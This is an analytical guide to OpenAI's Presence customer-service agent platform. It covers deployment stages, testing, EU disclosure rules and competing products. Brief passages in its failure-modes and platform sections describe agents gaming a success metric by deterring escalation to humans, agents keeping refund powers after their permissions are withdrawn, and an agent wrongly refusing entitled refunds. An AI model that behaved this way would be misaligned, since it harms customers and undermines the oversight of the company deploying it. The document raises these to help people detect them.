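The company that sells monthly plans at $60 adds an annual plan at $600, or $50 a month. A customer who cancels within 14 days gets a full refund. After that, the company refunds the remaining full months, so a customer who cancels at the end of the fourth month should get 8 × $50 = $400. Refunds on annual plans are larger, so the company wants a staff member to approve each one.

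Nobody tells the agent, so when an annual customer calls after four months, it applies the old rule and refuses the refund because the charge is more than 14 days old. Some callers insist on speaking to a person, and escalations about annual plans rise. Codex looks into those sessions and suggests a new instruction: "For annual plans, refund unused months. Ask staff to approve." It also suggests letting the refund tool accept up to $600 once someone has approved the payment, because the $100 ceiling would otherwise block nearly all of these refunds.

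Staff run the live version and the proposed version through the same staged calls:

| Staged call | Correct result | Live version | Proposed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly plan, charged 9 days ago | Refund $60 | Refunds $60 | Refunds $60 |
| Annual plan, bought 10 days ago | Refund $600 after approval | Escalates, because $600 is over the ceiling | Requests approval for $600 |
| Annual plan, cancelled after 4 months | Refund $400 after approval | Refuses | Requests approval for $400 |
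| Annual plan, cancelled after 4 months, but the customer logged in during only one of them | Refund $400 after approval | Refuses | Requests approval for $550 |

The new instruction fixes the problem that Codex found but creates another. In the last call, the agent counts three months in which the customer had the plan but never logged in as "unused months", so it proposes to refund 11 months instead of 8. The person who approves refunds might miss this when busy. Staff change the wording to "full months remaining on the plan" and run all four calls again.

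Both versions get the first call right, but the team needs it to check that the new rule hasn't changed how the agent treats monthly customers, who probably still make up most of its callers.

After approving the change, the company could send a tenth of its billing calls to the new version for a few days and keep the rest on the old one. OpenAI hasn't published the size or length of the rollout stages. If something goes wrong, the company can return to the old version, which stops further mistakes but doesn't recover money already paid out. Staff would have to find the affected customers in the action history and decide whether to ask for the money back.

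It would have been better to test the new rule before the annual plan went on sale, because Codex can investigate a problem only after it appears in the records, and by then customers have already received the wrong answer. The screenshot in OpenAI's post suggests that companies can use Presence to test a policy change when they decide to make it, instead of waiting for complaints.

The agent's records can also reveal problems that are better fixed outside the agent. SiliconANGLE notes that a software company could use its support agent's records to find the technical problems customers report most often. If many callers dispute a badly labelled charge, for instance, renaming it would take less work than teaching the agent to explain it, and would save customers the call.

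### Failures to expect, and where they would show

A missing rule is probably the easiest failure to notice if the agent escalates whenever it has no instruction, because many escalations will be about the same topic. If the agent improvises instead, the sign is that customers in the same position get different answers. Staff won't see that in a count of escalations, so they have to compare conversations about the same subject.

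An out-of-date policy is harder to spot because the agent may apply it consistently and politely. Graders may also give the agent full marks if they check against the same old policy. In the example above, annual customers who accepted the refusal and hung up would leave little trace of the mistake in the sessions. It might first appear in written complaints, in customers' disputes with their banks, or when an employee reverses one of the agent's decisions. A company should send that information to the team that runs the agent and give every rule a review date.

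A grader can also reward the wrong outcome. For example, it might count any call that ends without an escalation as a success. A caller who gives up in frustration then counts the same as one who got a refund, and an agent that makes it difficult to reach a person will score well. The problem can get worse after launch, because staff compare proposed changes partly by their scores and may approve a version that frustrates more callers. The warning sign is a rising score alongside more repeat calls and complaints. Reading twenty of the conversations graded as successes would probably reveal the problem within an hour.

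Other failures come from the agent's connections to other systems and to employees. If the billing team renames a field in its database, lookups may start to fail, and the action history should show a sudden run of errors. If calls are escalated with incomplete context, the employees who receive them will ask customers to repeat themselves. Asking those employees will reveal the problem long before it appears on a dashboard.

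Guardrails can also be too strict. Requiring approval for every refund over $20 would make the agent very safe, but callers would have to wait for staff to confirm $25 refunds. The signs would be long delays and a very high approval rate. If staff approve 99 out of 100 requests without changes, the company could check that they are actually reading the requests, and then consider raising the threshold.

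### What OpenAI leaves to each contract

OpenAI chooses which of its own models to combine for each Presence deployment and may change the combination later. For developers who use GPT-Live-1 directly, OpenAI suggests pairing it with Luna for high-volume tasks such as scheduling and with Astra for complex customer problems. A company using Presence might end up with a similar split. Any change of model can alter how the agent follows its instructions, so the company should rerun its tests even if the refund policy hasn't changed.

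Presence currently works over voice and chat. Email is not part of the standard offering, although OpenAI's engineers can work with a customer on needs that go beyond the product. The controls can also vary, since OpenAI says on its help page that a deployment "can include" simulations, approval steps, session records and rollback. A company that depends on one of these should get written confirmation that it is included.

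OpenAI and the customer also agree case by case on what the system logs, how it masks sensitive details, how long it keeps records, where it stores them and who can see them. These decisions affect both privacy and the improvement loop. If the customer deletes transcripts after a week, Codex will have trouble finding a problem that comes up twice a month. Keeping everything for years creates a privacy risk, because the customer then holds a large collection of recorded conversations about people's money.

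A customer should also ask what OpenAI learns from the calls. In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that "generalized insights from every deployment" inform its research and product development, but it did not explain what it removes to make an insight general. Kobsik (2026) noted in August, in *OpenAI Presence wants to make AI agents production-ready for businesses*, that OpenAI had mentioned trust mechanisms but had not explained how Presence would handle requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act. A European bank or insurer would need that explanation before its agent started taking calls.

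## Getting a Presence deployment: who qualifies, who does the work, and in what order

A company applies for Presence through its OpenAI account team. If OpenAI accepts, the two sides go through six stages, most of them before the agent takes its first real call.

### What "eligible" means

OpenAI's help page lists three conditions for a Presence deployment: workflow fit, implementation readiness and available delivery capacity. It gives no minimum for any of them, such as a number of calls a month, so a company can't work out in advance whether it qualifies.

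OpenAI designed Presence for organisations with large volumes of repeatable work that needs close oversight. It is a good match for a billing line that takes 50,000 calls a month about a few kinds of charge. A line that takes 30 calls a day about unusual contract disputes is a poor match, because the setup cost would be spread over few calls and written rules would cover little of the work.

OpenAI doesn't define readiness, but the stages of a deployment suggest what it involves. A company deploying Presence needs someone with the authority to settle the refund policy, technical staff who can provide access to the billing system, and reviewers with time to check the design. If its finance and customer service departments still disagree about refunds, it probably isn't ready, even if it gets many calls.

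OpenAI and its partners have a limited number of engineers to deploy Presence, and OpenAI hasn't explained how it ranks applicants when there aren't enough engineers for everyone. OpenAI's London job advertisement for forward deployed engineers mentions work with "our most strategic customers", which suggests that large accounts come first, although the advertisement covers the engineers' work in general, not just Presence.

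Presence has no price list either. OpenAI sets the price, features, capacity and service commitments, such as how quickly it will respond to a fault, separately for each customer. For a phone line, the service commitments may matter as much as the price, because the company needs to know whether OpenAI has promised to respond within the hour or on the next working day if the agent stops answering overnight.

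Engineers' time is probably a large part of the cost. *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, Zhao's (赵颖) Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, quotes Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's forward deployed engineering programme, as saying that a team usually has one to five engineers and that an engagement lasts from months to years. At the nearly $200,000 a year that Fore reported for the role, three engineers for six months would cost about $300,000 in pay alone. OpenAI could charge much more than that to cover its other costs, or less to win a customer it particularly wants.

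### The six stages

OpenAI hasn't published how long each stage takes or where deployments are usually delayed. Any estimate of the likely delays has to come from the work involved and from what analysts say about similar projects.

The customer and OpenAI begin by defining the business outcomes, the success criteria and the first workflows. The customer's main decision is what to count as success. The target should be specific enough to test, such as "resolve 60% of disputed charges without a transfer, with at most one wrong refund in 1,000" rather than "handle billing calls better". The customer should also measure how well its staff do the job now, or it will have nothing to compare the agent with. Many companies seem to skip this. In American Banker's *What BBVA and Goldman Sachs get from their new bet on OpenAI*, Neil Ward-Dutton of the research firm IDC cited a survey in which only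 half of organisations could point to any measurable value from their AI investments.

Disorganized processes commonly cause delays at this point. Ignacio Segovia of Altimetrik, an AI engineering company, told American Banker, "You cannot attach an autonomous agent to a broken, fragmented process". Altimetrik earns money from fixing such processes, but his point is hard to dispute. For example, if three departments have to approve a refund today, someone must decide whether the agent should wait for all three.

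The engineers may also suggest a different job from the one the customer had in mind. The Spanish bank BBVA originally wanted OpenAI to automate the writing of credit documents, which it did once a year. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth, falling AI prices*, OpenAI instead proposed a system that would assess credit risk continuously. That may well be more useful, but it is also a bigger project, and a customer with a simple billing problem should be prepared to turn down such a proposal.

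Next, the engineers connect the systems the agent needs and turn the customer's policies, permissions and escalation rules into instructions and limits for the agent. The customer decides what the agent may see and change. Old software and poor data are the obvious causes of delay. If the billing system has no safe way for another program to issue a refund, someone has to build one, possibly with help from the system's supplier. OpenAI also has to agree with each customer on how calls reach the agent and how the agent hands them to staff.

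The third stage is the security, privacy and legal review, in which the customer decides whether it can accept the design's risks. Reviewers cause the longest delays when they see the design late. For example, a privacy officer who learns of the project only after engineers have connected the customer database may ask them to redo part of the work. A company could involve its reviewers from the first meeting, even though OpenAI lists the review third.

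Arnaud Fournier, the Deployment Company's chief technology officer, told The Decoder that regulation hardly slows customers down any more. He said that once OpenAI can keep a customer's data in the EU and let the customer manage its own encryption keys, the conversation soon turns to results. But Fournier said he was "not the biggest expert in regulatory items", and he mostly meets companies that already want to work with OpenAI, so his experience wouldn't include those whose lawyers said no.

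In the fourth stage, the agent goes through simulations, evaluations and acceptance tests. In an acceptance test, the customer checks that it is getting what it agreed to buy. A single pass mark isn't enough, because the customer also has to decide which failures it can accept. Suppose the agent handles 196 of 200 staged calls correctly. The four failures might be acceptable if they were clumsy explanations, but not if they were refunds to callers the agent never verified. Testing takes longer if the customer left its success criteria vague, because the two sides then have to argue about whether a result counts as a failure.

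The company then releases the agent to a limited number of real callers and decides when to let it take more calls. Rare cases make this slow. If one call in 500 involves fraud and the agent takes 100 calls a day, it will handle about six fraud cases in a month. That is very little evidence about the calls that could do the most damage, so the company may want to keep the rollout small for longer or rely on more simulations.

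In the last stage, which lasts as long as the agent is in use, staff review the results and approve tested improvements. The customer has to decide who will be responsible for the agent once the engineers spend less time on it. Improvements will stall if that person also runs the call centre full-time. A second job for the agent, such as cancellations, would presumably need its own scoping and tests, and might have to wait for engineers again.

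In his interview, Fournier said that much of what companies were putting into live use had started six to twelve months earlier, which is a rough guide to the total time. He was talking about AI projects in general, and a Presence agent with one narrow job could be faster because much of the software already exists.

### What the agent must tell callers in the EU

The legal review must also cover the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. People who deal directly with an AI system must be told that it is AI by the time the interaction begins, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the rules, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

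On a phone call, the agent can comply by saying at the start that it is an AI. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, a law firm's summary of the guidelines, warns that neither calling the system an "assistant" nor burying a notice in the terms and conditions is enough. So "Hi, I'm Anna, your billing assistant" would fail, but "You're speaking to an AI agent for Northgate Broadband" (an invented company) should pass.

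An autonomous agent also has to say who it is acting for, and repeat this at key steps such as authorisation. In the billing example, the agent could name the company again when it asks the caller to confirm the refund. This matters even more for outbound sales calls, another use OpenAI suggests for Presence, because the person who answers didn't choose to contact the company.

*Always read the label*, an analysis by the law firm Reed Smith, advises companies to assume that help-desk assistants don't qualify for the exception for cases where it is obvious that a person is talking to a machine. It adds that human review of an agent's output doesn't by itself remove the duty to disclose, so a Presence agent that needs staff approval for large refunds must still identify itself as AI. The rule protects any "natural person", which should include employees who call an internal IT help desk.

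It is less clear who is responsible for all this. The duty falls on the provider, which the Commission describes as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. That suggests OpenAI, which develops Presence and sells it under its own name. But a bank that has an agent built and presents it to callers as its own may also be a provider. The contract should therefore state who writes the opening announcement, who tests it, and who checks that it is still in place after each update. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

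Another part of Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it, which probably covers an agent's voice. Systems on the EU market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to Stephenson Harwood, a company can rely on the marking its model supplier builds in, but must still be able to show that it works. Kobsik noted that OpenAI had given no legal detail by August, so a European buyer should ask in writing how Presence complies.

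### The engineers and the Deployment Company

OpenAI's forward deployed engineers, selected partners or both carry out each Presence deployment. OpenAI's job advertisement *Manager Technical Deployment Leads (TDL)* describes leads who turn a customer's goals into a technical plan and then coordinate engineers, researchers and the customer's own teams. For the billing agent, the customer would probably call this lead if the project fell behind.

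OpenAI employs some forward deployed engineers itself. Others work for the Deployment Company, which OpenAI controls as majority owner. OpenAI announced the company in May with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators. The investment firm TPG leads the group, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. OpenAI named 15 of the 19, including the consultancies Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey.

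Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reported terms that OpenAI left out of its announcement. The deal valued the Deployment Company at $10 billion before the new money, and investors get a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%, with a cap on their profits. Axios didn't say whether the 17.5% is a yearly figure. If it is, investors would be owed about $700 million a year on the $4 billion in new money, which would put the company under considerable pressure to charge high fees, grow quickly or both. WinBuzzer (2026) noted at the launch that the company had not disclosed its prices or first customers.

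The Deployment Company has grown mainly by buying other firms. It began with Tomoro, a British consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, whose clients included Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. The purchase still needed regulatory approval in May but seems to have gone through, since Slaughter and May, a law firm that advised OpenAI on the deal, writes that it "brought" Tomoro's staff into the Deployment Company. In July the company agreed to buy Northslope, an applied AI firm whose founders came from Palantir. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that the deal, which still needed regulatory approval, would bring the total to hundreds of engineers.

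The best-documented result comes from BBVA. A team at the bank had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk that was less than 60% accurate. Fran Martínez López, who heads risk transformation there, said an OpenAI engineer showed the team a different way to build it, including a group of agents that check other agents' work. Accuracy rose to 80%, according to Zhao.

This cuts the errors at least in half, but the tool is still wrong a fifth of the time, and nobody has explained how this was measured. The engineer may not deserve all the credit. Fournier told The Decoder that OpenAI's system for BBVA improved sharply between GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.5. If he meant the same tool, better models account for part of the gain. A credit analyst can also check a doubtful result before the bank lends money, while a caller who gets a wrong answer has usually hung up before anyone notices.

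This case is weak evidence about the Deployment Company, because Zhao's article credits an OpenAI engineer and says the company was still choosing its first clients at about the time Presence went on sale. The same caution applies to OpenAI's web page about the Deployment Company. One of its two case studies is about John Deere, whose farmers cut their chemical use by "up to 70%" with AI recommendations, but OpenAI's engineers had been doing such work for years before the separate company existed.

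### Whether the Deployment Company delivers Presence

OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the Deployment Company delivers Presence, though trade press coverage has linked the two. OpenAI's launch post says that "OpenAI Forward Deployed Engineers and select global systems integrators" lead the deployments. It doesn't mention the Deployment Company, which OpenAI had announced ten weeks earlier.

OpenAI's own engineers probably did the early Presence work. The Deployment Company can hardly have had much experience with Presence by July if it was still selecting its first clients. OpenAI also says on its page about the Deployment Company that the company's teams build custom systems "instead of starting with a generalized product", whereas Presence is a product that OpenAI adapts to each customer.

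But OpenAI's work and the Deployment Company's can easily overlap. OpenAI planned to lend the Deployment Company some of its engineers, and it promised in May that customers would have a unified experience whichever of the two they worked with. The custom work that OpenAI offers some Presence customers also sounds a lot like the Deployment Company's business, so some of the Deployment Company's engineers will probably work on Presence agents at some point.

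A buyer can settle the question for its own project by asking which company will sign the contract and employ the engineers. The answer could affect the price, who is liable for mistakes, and who is responsible for meeting deadlines.

### Early users that are also investors

BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company. Cleary Gottlieb's *BBVA’s Founding Partnership in the OpenAI Deployment Company* (2026) confirms that the law firm represented the bank in the investment. As a design partner for Presence, BBVA also helps OpenAI shape the product, and it supplied the customer quotation in the launch post.

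OpenAI's list of investors also includes SoftBank Corp., and in the Presence launch post, OpenAI says "SoftBank" is testing customer conversations in Japanese. These may be the same company, but the post doesn't give the full name. IAG, the other early user in the post, isn't among the 15 investors OpenAI has named.

BBVA has a financial interest in OpenAI's services doing well, and as a design partner it probably gets more attention than an ordinary customer would. Its praise may still be sincere, since a bank may invest in a supplier because it likes the supplier's work. Gilles Ubaghs of the advisory firm Datos Insights told American Banker that BBVA "always seems to be first on every new tech wave", so other banks may not be able to infer much from its decision to join. A prospective customer would learn more from a reference call with a company that has no stake in OpenAI and had to wait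 its turn.

### What a customer gains and gives up

The main benefit of the managed route is working with people who have seen similar projects fail. BBVA's credit team had months of experience with its own tool and still benefited from one engineer who knew a better design. A company building its first voice agent is likely to make mistakes that an experienced team would avoid, and some of those mistakes would affect customers.

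It also helps to have one supplier responsible for the result. If a company combines one firm's voice model with another's testing software and its own guardrails, each supplier can blame the others for a wrong refund. OpenAI supplies all of these parts with Presence. The advantage shrinks if a systems integrator connects the billing system, because that adds a second supplier. The Decoder found that Fournier left the division of work between OpenAI's engineers and the consultancies unclear, so the contract needs to specify who fixes what.

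Consultancies can offer access to boards and senior executives that OpenAI may lack. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, argued in the report Zhao summarised that AI laboratories don't have the access they need to discuss wider changes to a business. OpenAI replied that it regularly talks to boards about AI. It has nevertheless put $150 million into a partner network that includes BCG, Bain and Accenture. For a billing line, the wider changes include changes to employees' work. Once the agent takes the simple calls, employees will spend all day on fraud, angry customers and odd cases, and they may need different training and fewer calls per shift.

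Companies could wait a long time for a deployment. OpenAI says the Deployment Company's investors and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. If a tenth of those each wanted a team of three engineers at the same time, they would need 600 engineers, and the Deployment Company has hundreds in total. Not all of these businesses will want Presence, and OpenAI also has its own engineers, but a company with no connection to the investors has reason to ask for a start date before it cancels other plans.

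The cost of depending on OpenAI is harder to estimate. The Decoder describes deep integration by OpenAI's engineers as a stronger form of lock-in than ordinary API use. Presence runs only on OpenAI's models, and if OpenAI's staff also wrote the agent's instructions and tests, the customer may struggle to leave or to negotiate a renewal. The customer can protect itself by keeping its own copies of the policies, the staged test calls and the code that connects its systems. Its employees should also share the work from the start, so that at least two of them can explain why the agent behaves as it does.

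### Access in December 2026

Presence appears to still be in limited general availability. In September, OpenAI still described it on the Presence site as "not yet available as a self-serve product", and the company doesn't seem to have announced any change since. The word "yet" suggests that OpenAI may eventually offer self-serve access, but it has given no date.

One report in November described code for an unreleased Presence editor in ChatGPT's desktop app. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the editor, and software companies often abandon features at that stage. Even a finished editor might only let existing customers change agents OpenAI had already set up for them.

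While it waits, an interested company can write down its refund rules, collect a sample of real calls and build a test copy of its billing system. It would also need all three to build the agent on the API, so little of that work would be wasted if OpenAI turned it down.

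## Choosing between the offerings for a given job

A company can rule out most of the wrong choices by asking who will talk to the agent and who will build it. If customers will talk to it, a workspace agent is unsuitable. If the company has no developers and doesn't want to hire any, it can't build on the API. In early December 2026, Presence and its four main alternatives compared as follows:

| | Presence | Frontier | Workspace agents | Deployment Company | Direct API use |
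|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds | OpenAI's engineers, partners or both, with the customer | The customer, OpenAI or other vendors | Employees | Its engineers, with the client | The company's developers |
| Who uses the agent | Customers or employees | Employees in most published examples | Employees | Depends on the project | Anyone the company chooses |
| Channel | Voice or chat | ChatGPT and business applications | ChatGPT and Slack | Depends on the project | Whatever the developers connect |
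| Scope | One defined job per agent | Many agents across a company | One repeatable task | A custom system | Whatever the developers write |
| Testing before launch | Simulations, graders and acceptance tests | Built-in evaluation, with few public details | Preview with sample requests | Depends on the contract | The company's own tests |
| How changes get approved | Staff test and approve each change | No public description | Any editor can publish a change | Depends on the contract | The company's own process |
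| Price basis | Individual quote | No public price | Credits, by tokens used | No public price | Tokens or minutes used |
| Access | Limited general availability | Limited release in February, current status unclear | Eligible ChatGPT plans | By negotiation | Open to developers |

The Deployment Company mainly sells engineers' work, so what a client gets depends almost entirely on the contract. Its engineers could presumably build on the API, Frontier or both.

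Only workspace agents and the API have public prices, so a company can estimate the cost of either before talking to a salesperson. A company that prefers Presence should still estimate the cost of using the API, so that it has a figure to compare with OpenAI's quote for Presence.

### OpenAI's line between Presence and workspace agents

On its help page, OpenAI describes Presence as a separate product for "production workflows that require integrations, testing, guardrails, monitoring, and deployment support". Employees create and manage workspace agents inside ChatGPT and Slack, but nobody can make a Presence agent in the ChatGPT builder.

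A refund agent that a billing manager builds in ChatGPT is therefore not the first version of a Presence agent, and OpenAI's help pages don't describe a way to convert one into the other. The manager's written instructions would still be useful, since OpenAI's engineers will need the refund rules in some form.

Kobsik describes workspace agents as mostly for internal use, and Presence as for both customer service and internal workflows, so companies mainly have to choose between them for internal work. For example, one workspace agent that OpenAI built for itself checks employees' software requests against company policy. OpenAI also suggests using Presence for an IT help desk that covers software, password resets and account access.

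The choice should probably depend mainly on how much harm a mistake could do. If an agent wrongly tells an employee that a program isn't on the approved list, a colleague can correct it the same day. Resetting a password for an impostor is much harder to put right. So a workspace agent seems fine for software requests, while password resets need the caller verification and staged tests of a Presence deployment. A company that handles only a few dozen resets a week should probably leave them to its IT staff.

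### Whether Presence runs on Frontier

It isn't clear how Presence relates to Frontier, and a buyer could easily take them for the same product. OpenAI doesn't mention Frontier in the launch post, help page or product page for Presence, but it describes the two in similar words. In February, it introduced Frontier as a platform to "build, deploy, and manage" agents. On the help page, it calls Presence a "managed enterprise platform" for "building, deploying, operating, and continuously improving" them.

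Presence might run on Frontier's technology, be a separate system that can connect to Frontier, or have no technical connection to it. The best clue is a diagram in the February post that shows "OpenAI Agents" on top of Frontier's shared layers, next to a company's own agents and those of other vendors. A Presence agent seems to belong there, but OpenAI published the diagram more than five months before it launched Presence and may have had other agents in mind.

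Whether Presence can use work already done in Frontier affects what a project costs. Suppose a company has connected its billing database to Frontier and defined what the charge codes mean. If Presence can use that work, the engineers can skip part of the integration. If it can't, the company pays for some of the work twice and has to set permissions in two places. The billing agent might then still be able to issue refunds through Presence after someone withdraws its access in Frontier.

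A company that has Frontier should ask OpenAI to demonstrate a Presence agent reading a customer record through Frontier. A company that wants only Presence should ask whether it also needs Frontier, though nothing in OpenAI's description of a deployment suggests it does.

OpenAI also did not say at launch which regions it would offer Presence in, as 钟 (2026) pointed out in the Chinese trade press article *OpenAI亲自下场搅动千亿AI客服市场*. BBVA is exploring it for customers in Mexico and SoftBank is testing it in Japanese, so OpenAI evidently doesn't restrict it to American companies.

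### The products launched around Presence

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July, thirteen days before Presence. In *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Work, an agentic tool for automating business workflows*, Wheatley (2026) describes it as a mode in ChatGPT that acts across a user's connected apps, files and desktop. It can turn one prompt into a spreadsheet, slide presentation or dashboard, and it asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI said it could work on a project for hours.

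ChatGPT Work and workspace agents overlap a good deal. For example, either could produce a weekly report. The main difference seems to be that ChatGPT Work does a job for the person who asks, while a whole team can use and edit a workspace agent. Neither is a substitute for a Presence agent that answers customers' phone calls.

Dots followed on 29 September. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". According to the Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), each dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and learns from its user's feedback. People can reach their dot through ChatGPT, Slack, Teams, text message or voice call. OpenAI also announced specialist dots for organisations, which it is bringing to Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing a company's agents.

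Specialist dots sound especially similar to workspace agents, and a company may struggle to explain to its staff why it has both. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots were on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise and available on the Business plans by 2 December. OpenAI launched workspace agents off by default for Enterprise customers, so many of those customers' employees may come across a dot first.

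It is unclear whether dots will replace workspace agents. OpenAI was still selling workspace agents alongside dots in late November, but they ran on the older GPT-5.6, while dots launched on GPT-6 Astra. A team that builds a workspace agent now should keep its instructions and reference files outside ChatGPT in case it has to move them.

Dots and Presence overlap much less, because a dot works for its user and a Presence agent works for the company that deploys it. The two may well talk to each other, though. In one of OpenAI's December examples, a dot notices that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Another dot spots an unexpected rise in an internet bill. A company that runs a billing line should decide whether its agent may discuss an account with a customer's dot, and how the dot can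 prove that the customer agreed.

Business Agents, which OpenAI launched in beta on 10 November, are more like Presence because they talk to a company's customers. OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* says they are starting with eligible online shops and online service businesses in the US. *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* (Constantin, 2026) explains that when a business appears in a ChatGPT answer, the user can open its profile and chat with its agent. The agent answers from the company's product details and must get the user's explicit approval for a purchase or to share personal data. The business can also pay to use the agent in an advertisement.

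This overlaps with the sales conversations that OpenAI suggests for Presence. A shop whose customers mostly ask about sizes and prices could try a Business Agent first, without waiting for engineers. But a Business Agent works inside ChatGPT, and buyers still have to pay on the shop's own website. Constantin doesn't describe any ability to look up accounts or issue refunds, tasks that make up most of a billing line's work.

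None of these launches has replaced Presence, and Presence hasn't replaced workspace agents or the API.

### A weekly sales report for one team

A workspace agent suits a sales team that wants a weekly report on the deals it won and lost. OpenAI built one for almost exactly this job, the Weekly Metrics Reporter, which pulls data every Friday, creates charts, writes a summary and shares the report with the team.

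The team should choose a workspace agent because only colleagues read the report and a weekly run costs very little. The job is far too small for Presence. Frontier could do it, but one report doesn't justify adopting a company-wide platform.

If only the head of sales reads the report, ChatGPT Work or a dot would work just as well. A shared agent makes more sense when several people depend on the report, because someone else can fix the agent while its builder is on holiday.

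If the company used the report to calculate bonuses, the team could still use a workspace agent, but a wrong total would cost somebody money. The agent should list the figures behind each total, and a person should check them before anyone gets paid.

### Twenty agents from several vendors

In this case, a company has twenty agents, some that its staff built and others that came with software from different suppliers. All of them need customer data, which the company keeps in five systems.

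If each of 20 agents needs all five systems, the company has to maintain 100 connections. With a shared layer, it needs 25, one for each agent and one for each system. Real agents rarely need every system, so the saving will be smaller, but it grows with each new agent.

OpenAI designed Frontier for managing a company's agents, including those from other suppliers, and Axios also described it as a way for large companies to manage "fleets" of agents. Presence would be the wrong choice here because it gives each agent only the information it needs for one job, and OpenAI doesn't offer it for managing other suppliers' agents.

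Frontier is the right choice only if it works with the other vendors' agents, and OpenAI's promise of open standards isn't enough to show that it will. The company should test three agents before it commits to twenty: one of its own, one from a large supplier, and the one it expects to cause the most trouble. It should then withdraw each agent's permissions in Frontier and check whether the agent loses access. A vendor's agent might read shared data through Frontier but make changes through the vendor's own account, in which case Frontier couldn't stop it from making a bad change.

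If OpenAI can't offer access soon, the company shouldn't leave twenty agents unmanaged while it waits. It could compare Frontier with Microsoft Agent 365, or start by listing what each agent can read and change and who is responsible for it. It will need that list whichever platform it chooses.

### A high-volume billing line

The third company receives 50,000 billing calls a month, most of them about a few kinds of charge. Workspace agents can't take the calls, and with Frontier someone would still have to build the agent. The realistic options are Presence, the API, and another supplier of customer-service agents such as Sierra or Decagon.

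At this volume, even an expensive project can pay for itself. 钟 puts the cost of a customer-service interaction at $13.50 with human help and $1.84 with AI self-service, a difference of $11.66. If the agent deals with half of the calls alone, the company saves:

25,000 × $11.66 = $291,500 a month

That is probably too optimistic, because the costs are market-wide figures, half is only an assumption, and a Presence call may cost a lot more than $1.84. But even if the real saving is only a fifth as large, about $58,000 a month, the company would recover a setup cost of $300,000 (roughly the pay of three engineers for six months) in a little over five months.

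The company can compare OpenAI's quote for Presence with the cost of using the API. At $0.05 a minute, voice for 50,000 ten-minute calls a month costs $25,000, before charges for the second model and the phone line. If OpenAI quotes $100,000 a month for Presence, the company can ask what it gets for the difference.

A company with no experience of voice agents should apply for Presence, because its calls fit the product and mistakes with refunds cost enough to justify paying for experienced engineers. If the company already has developers who run a voice system, the API is probably the better choice, because they can use the same voice model and keep control of the rest of the system.

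The wait could also decide the choice, because each month of delay costs the company $58,000 in lost savings, even on the cautious estimate. If OpenAI can't offer a start date, a slightly worse agent that another supplier can deliver sooner may be worth more than a better one next year.

### A small firm, and a company that must be able to switch models

None of the five options suits a small firm's phone line very well. Suppose the firm gets 30 calls a day, or about 600 a month. If an agent handles half of them and saves the full $11.66 per call, the firm saves about $3,500 a month. At that rate, it would take more than seven years to recover a setup cost of $300,000. OpenAI would probably not accept the firm for Presence anyway, and a firm this size rarely has developers to build and maintain a voice agent.

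OpenAI has products for small firms, but they are mainly for office work. It promotes its ChatGPT Business plan to them with dots and Codex. Its small-business programme offers guides to ChatGPT Work and plugins from partners such as Dropbox. OpenAI reports that 78% of participants at its small-business events last year built a working AI workflow in one day, and that 42% saved more than five hours a week with AI. Owners who sign up are probably keener on AI than most, but the figures suggest a small firm can get useful help without hiring engineers.

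The firm should use ChatGPT Business to draft replies and sort complaints, but consider another vendor if it wants software to answer customers. According to 钟, Salesforce charges about $2 per conversation for its Agentforce agents, or about $1,200 a month for 600 conversations. The firm would need to check that this price covers phone calls and that there is no large minimum contract. It could also keep answering the phone itself, which seems reasonable at 30 calls a day.

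Presence is also a poor fit for a company that must be able to switch models, even if the company gets many calls, because it runs on a combination of OpenAI models that OpenAI chooses. For example, a bank's risk department might insist on a second model supplier in case the first has an outage or raises its prices. Frontier can manage agents from different vendors, but that doesn't let a company swap the model inside one of those agents.

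A developer using the API can pair GPT-Live-1 with another provider's reasoning model, but the voice model would still come from OpenAI. A bank that needs a replacement for both the voice and reasoning models has to keep its refund rules, identity checks and test calls in its own software and connect each supplier's models to that software.

The bank could instead buy from a company that already works with several models. 钟 notes that Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers may not be able to choose between them, though, and Fin may not keep working if one becomes unavailable, so the bank should ask Intercom about both.

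Whichever route it takes, the bank should also run its staged calls regularly on the backup model. Instructions that work with one model can fail with another, and the bank might otherwise discover this during an outage. The extra testing makes every policy change more expensive, so a company that would like the option to switch but doesn't need it may decide it isn't worth the money.

### What Presence adds

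Very little of what a Presence agent does on a call was new in July 2026. Nearly a year earlier, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says New Speech-to-Speech Model Designed for Customer Support* reported that OpenAI had made its API for live voice agents generally available, with a model trained for customer support that could call tools. A capable team could have built a billing agent with that model, or with the better one OpenAI released in May 2026.

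Frontier already had much of the rest of what Presence includes. In February, OpenAI offered Frontier customers built-in evaluation, agents with their own permissions and guardrails, and engineers to work alongside their teams. It also promised that what those engineers learned would help improve its models, and it made a similar promise for Presence in July.

Presence's most likely new capability is the process in which Codex proposes changes to a live agent and staff test them. OpenAI said in February that agents on Frontier would improve with experience, but didn't describe a process like this. It has also described Presence's graders in more detail than Frontier's evaluation tools.

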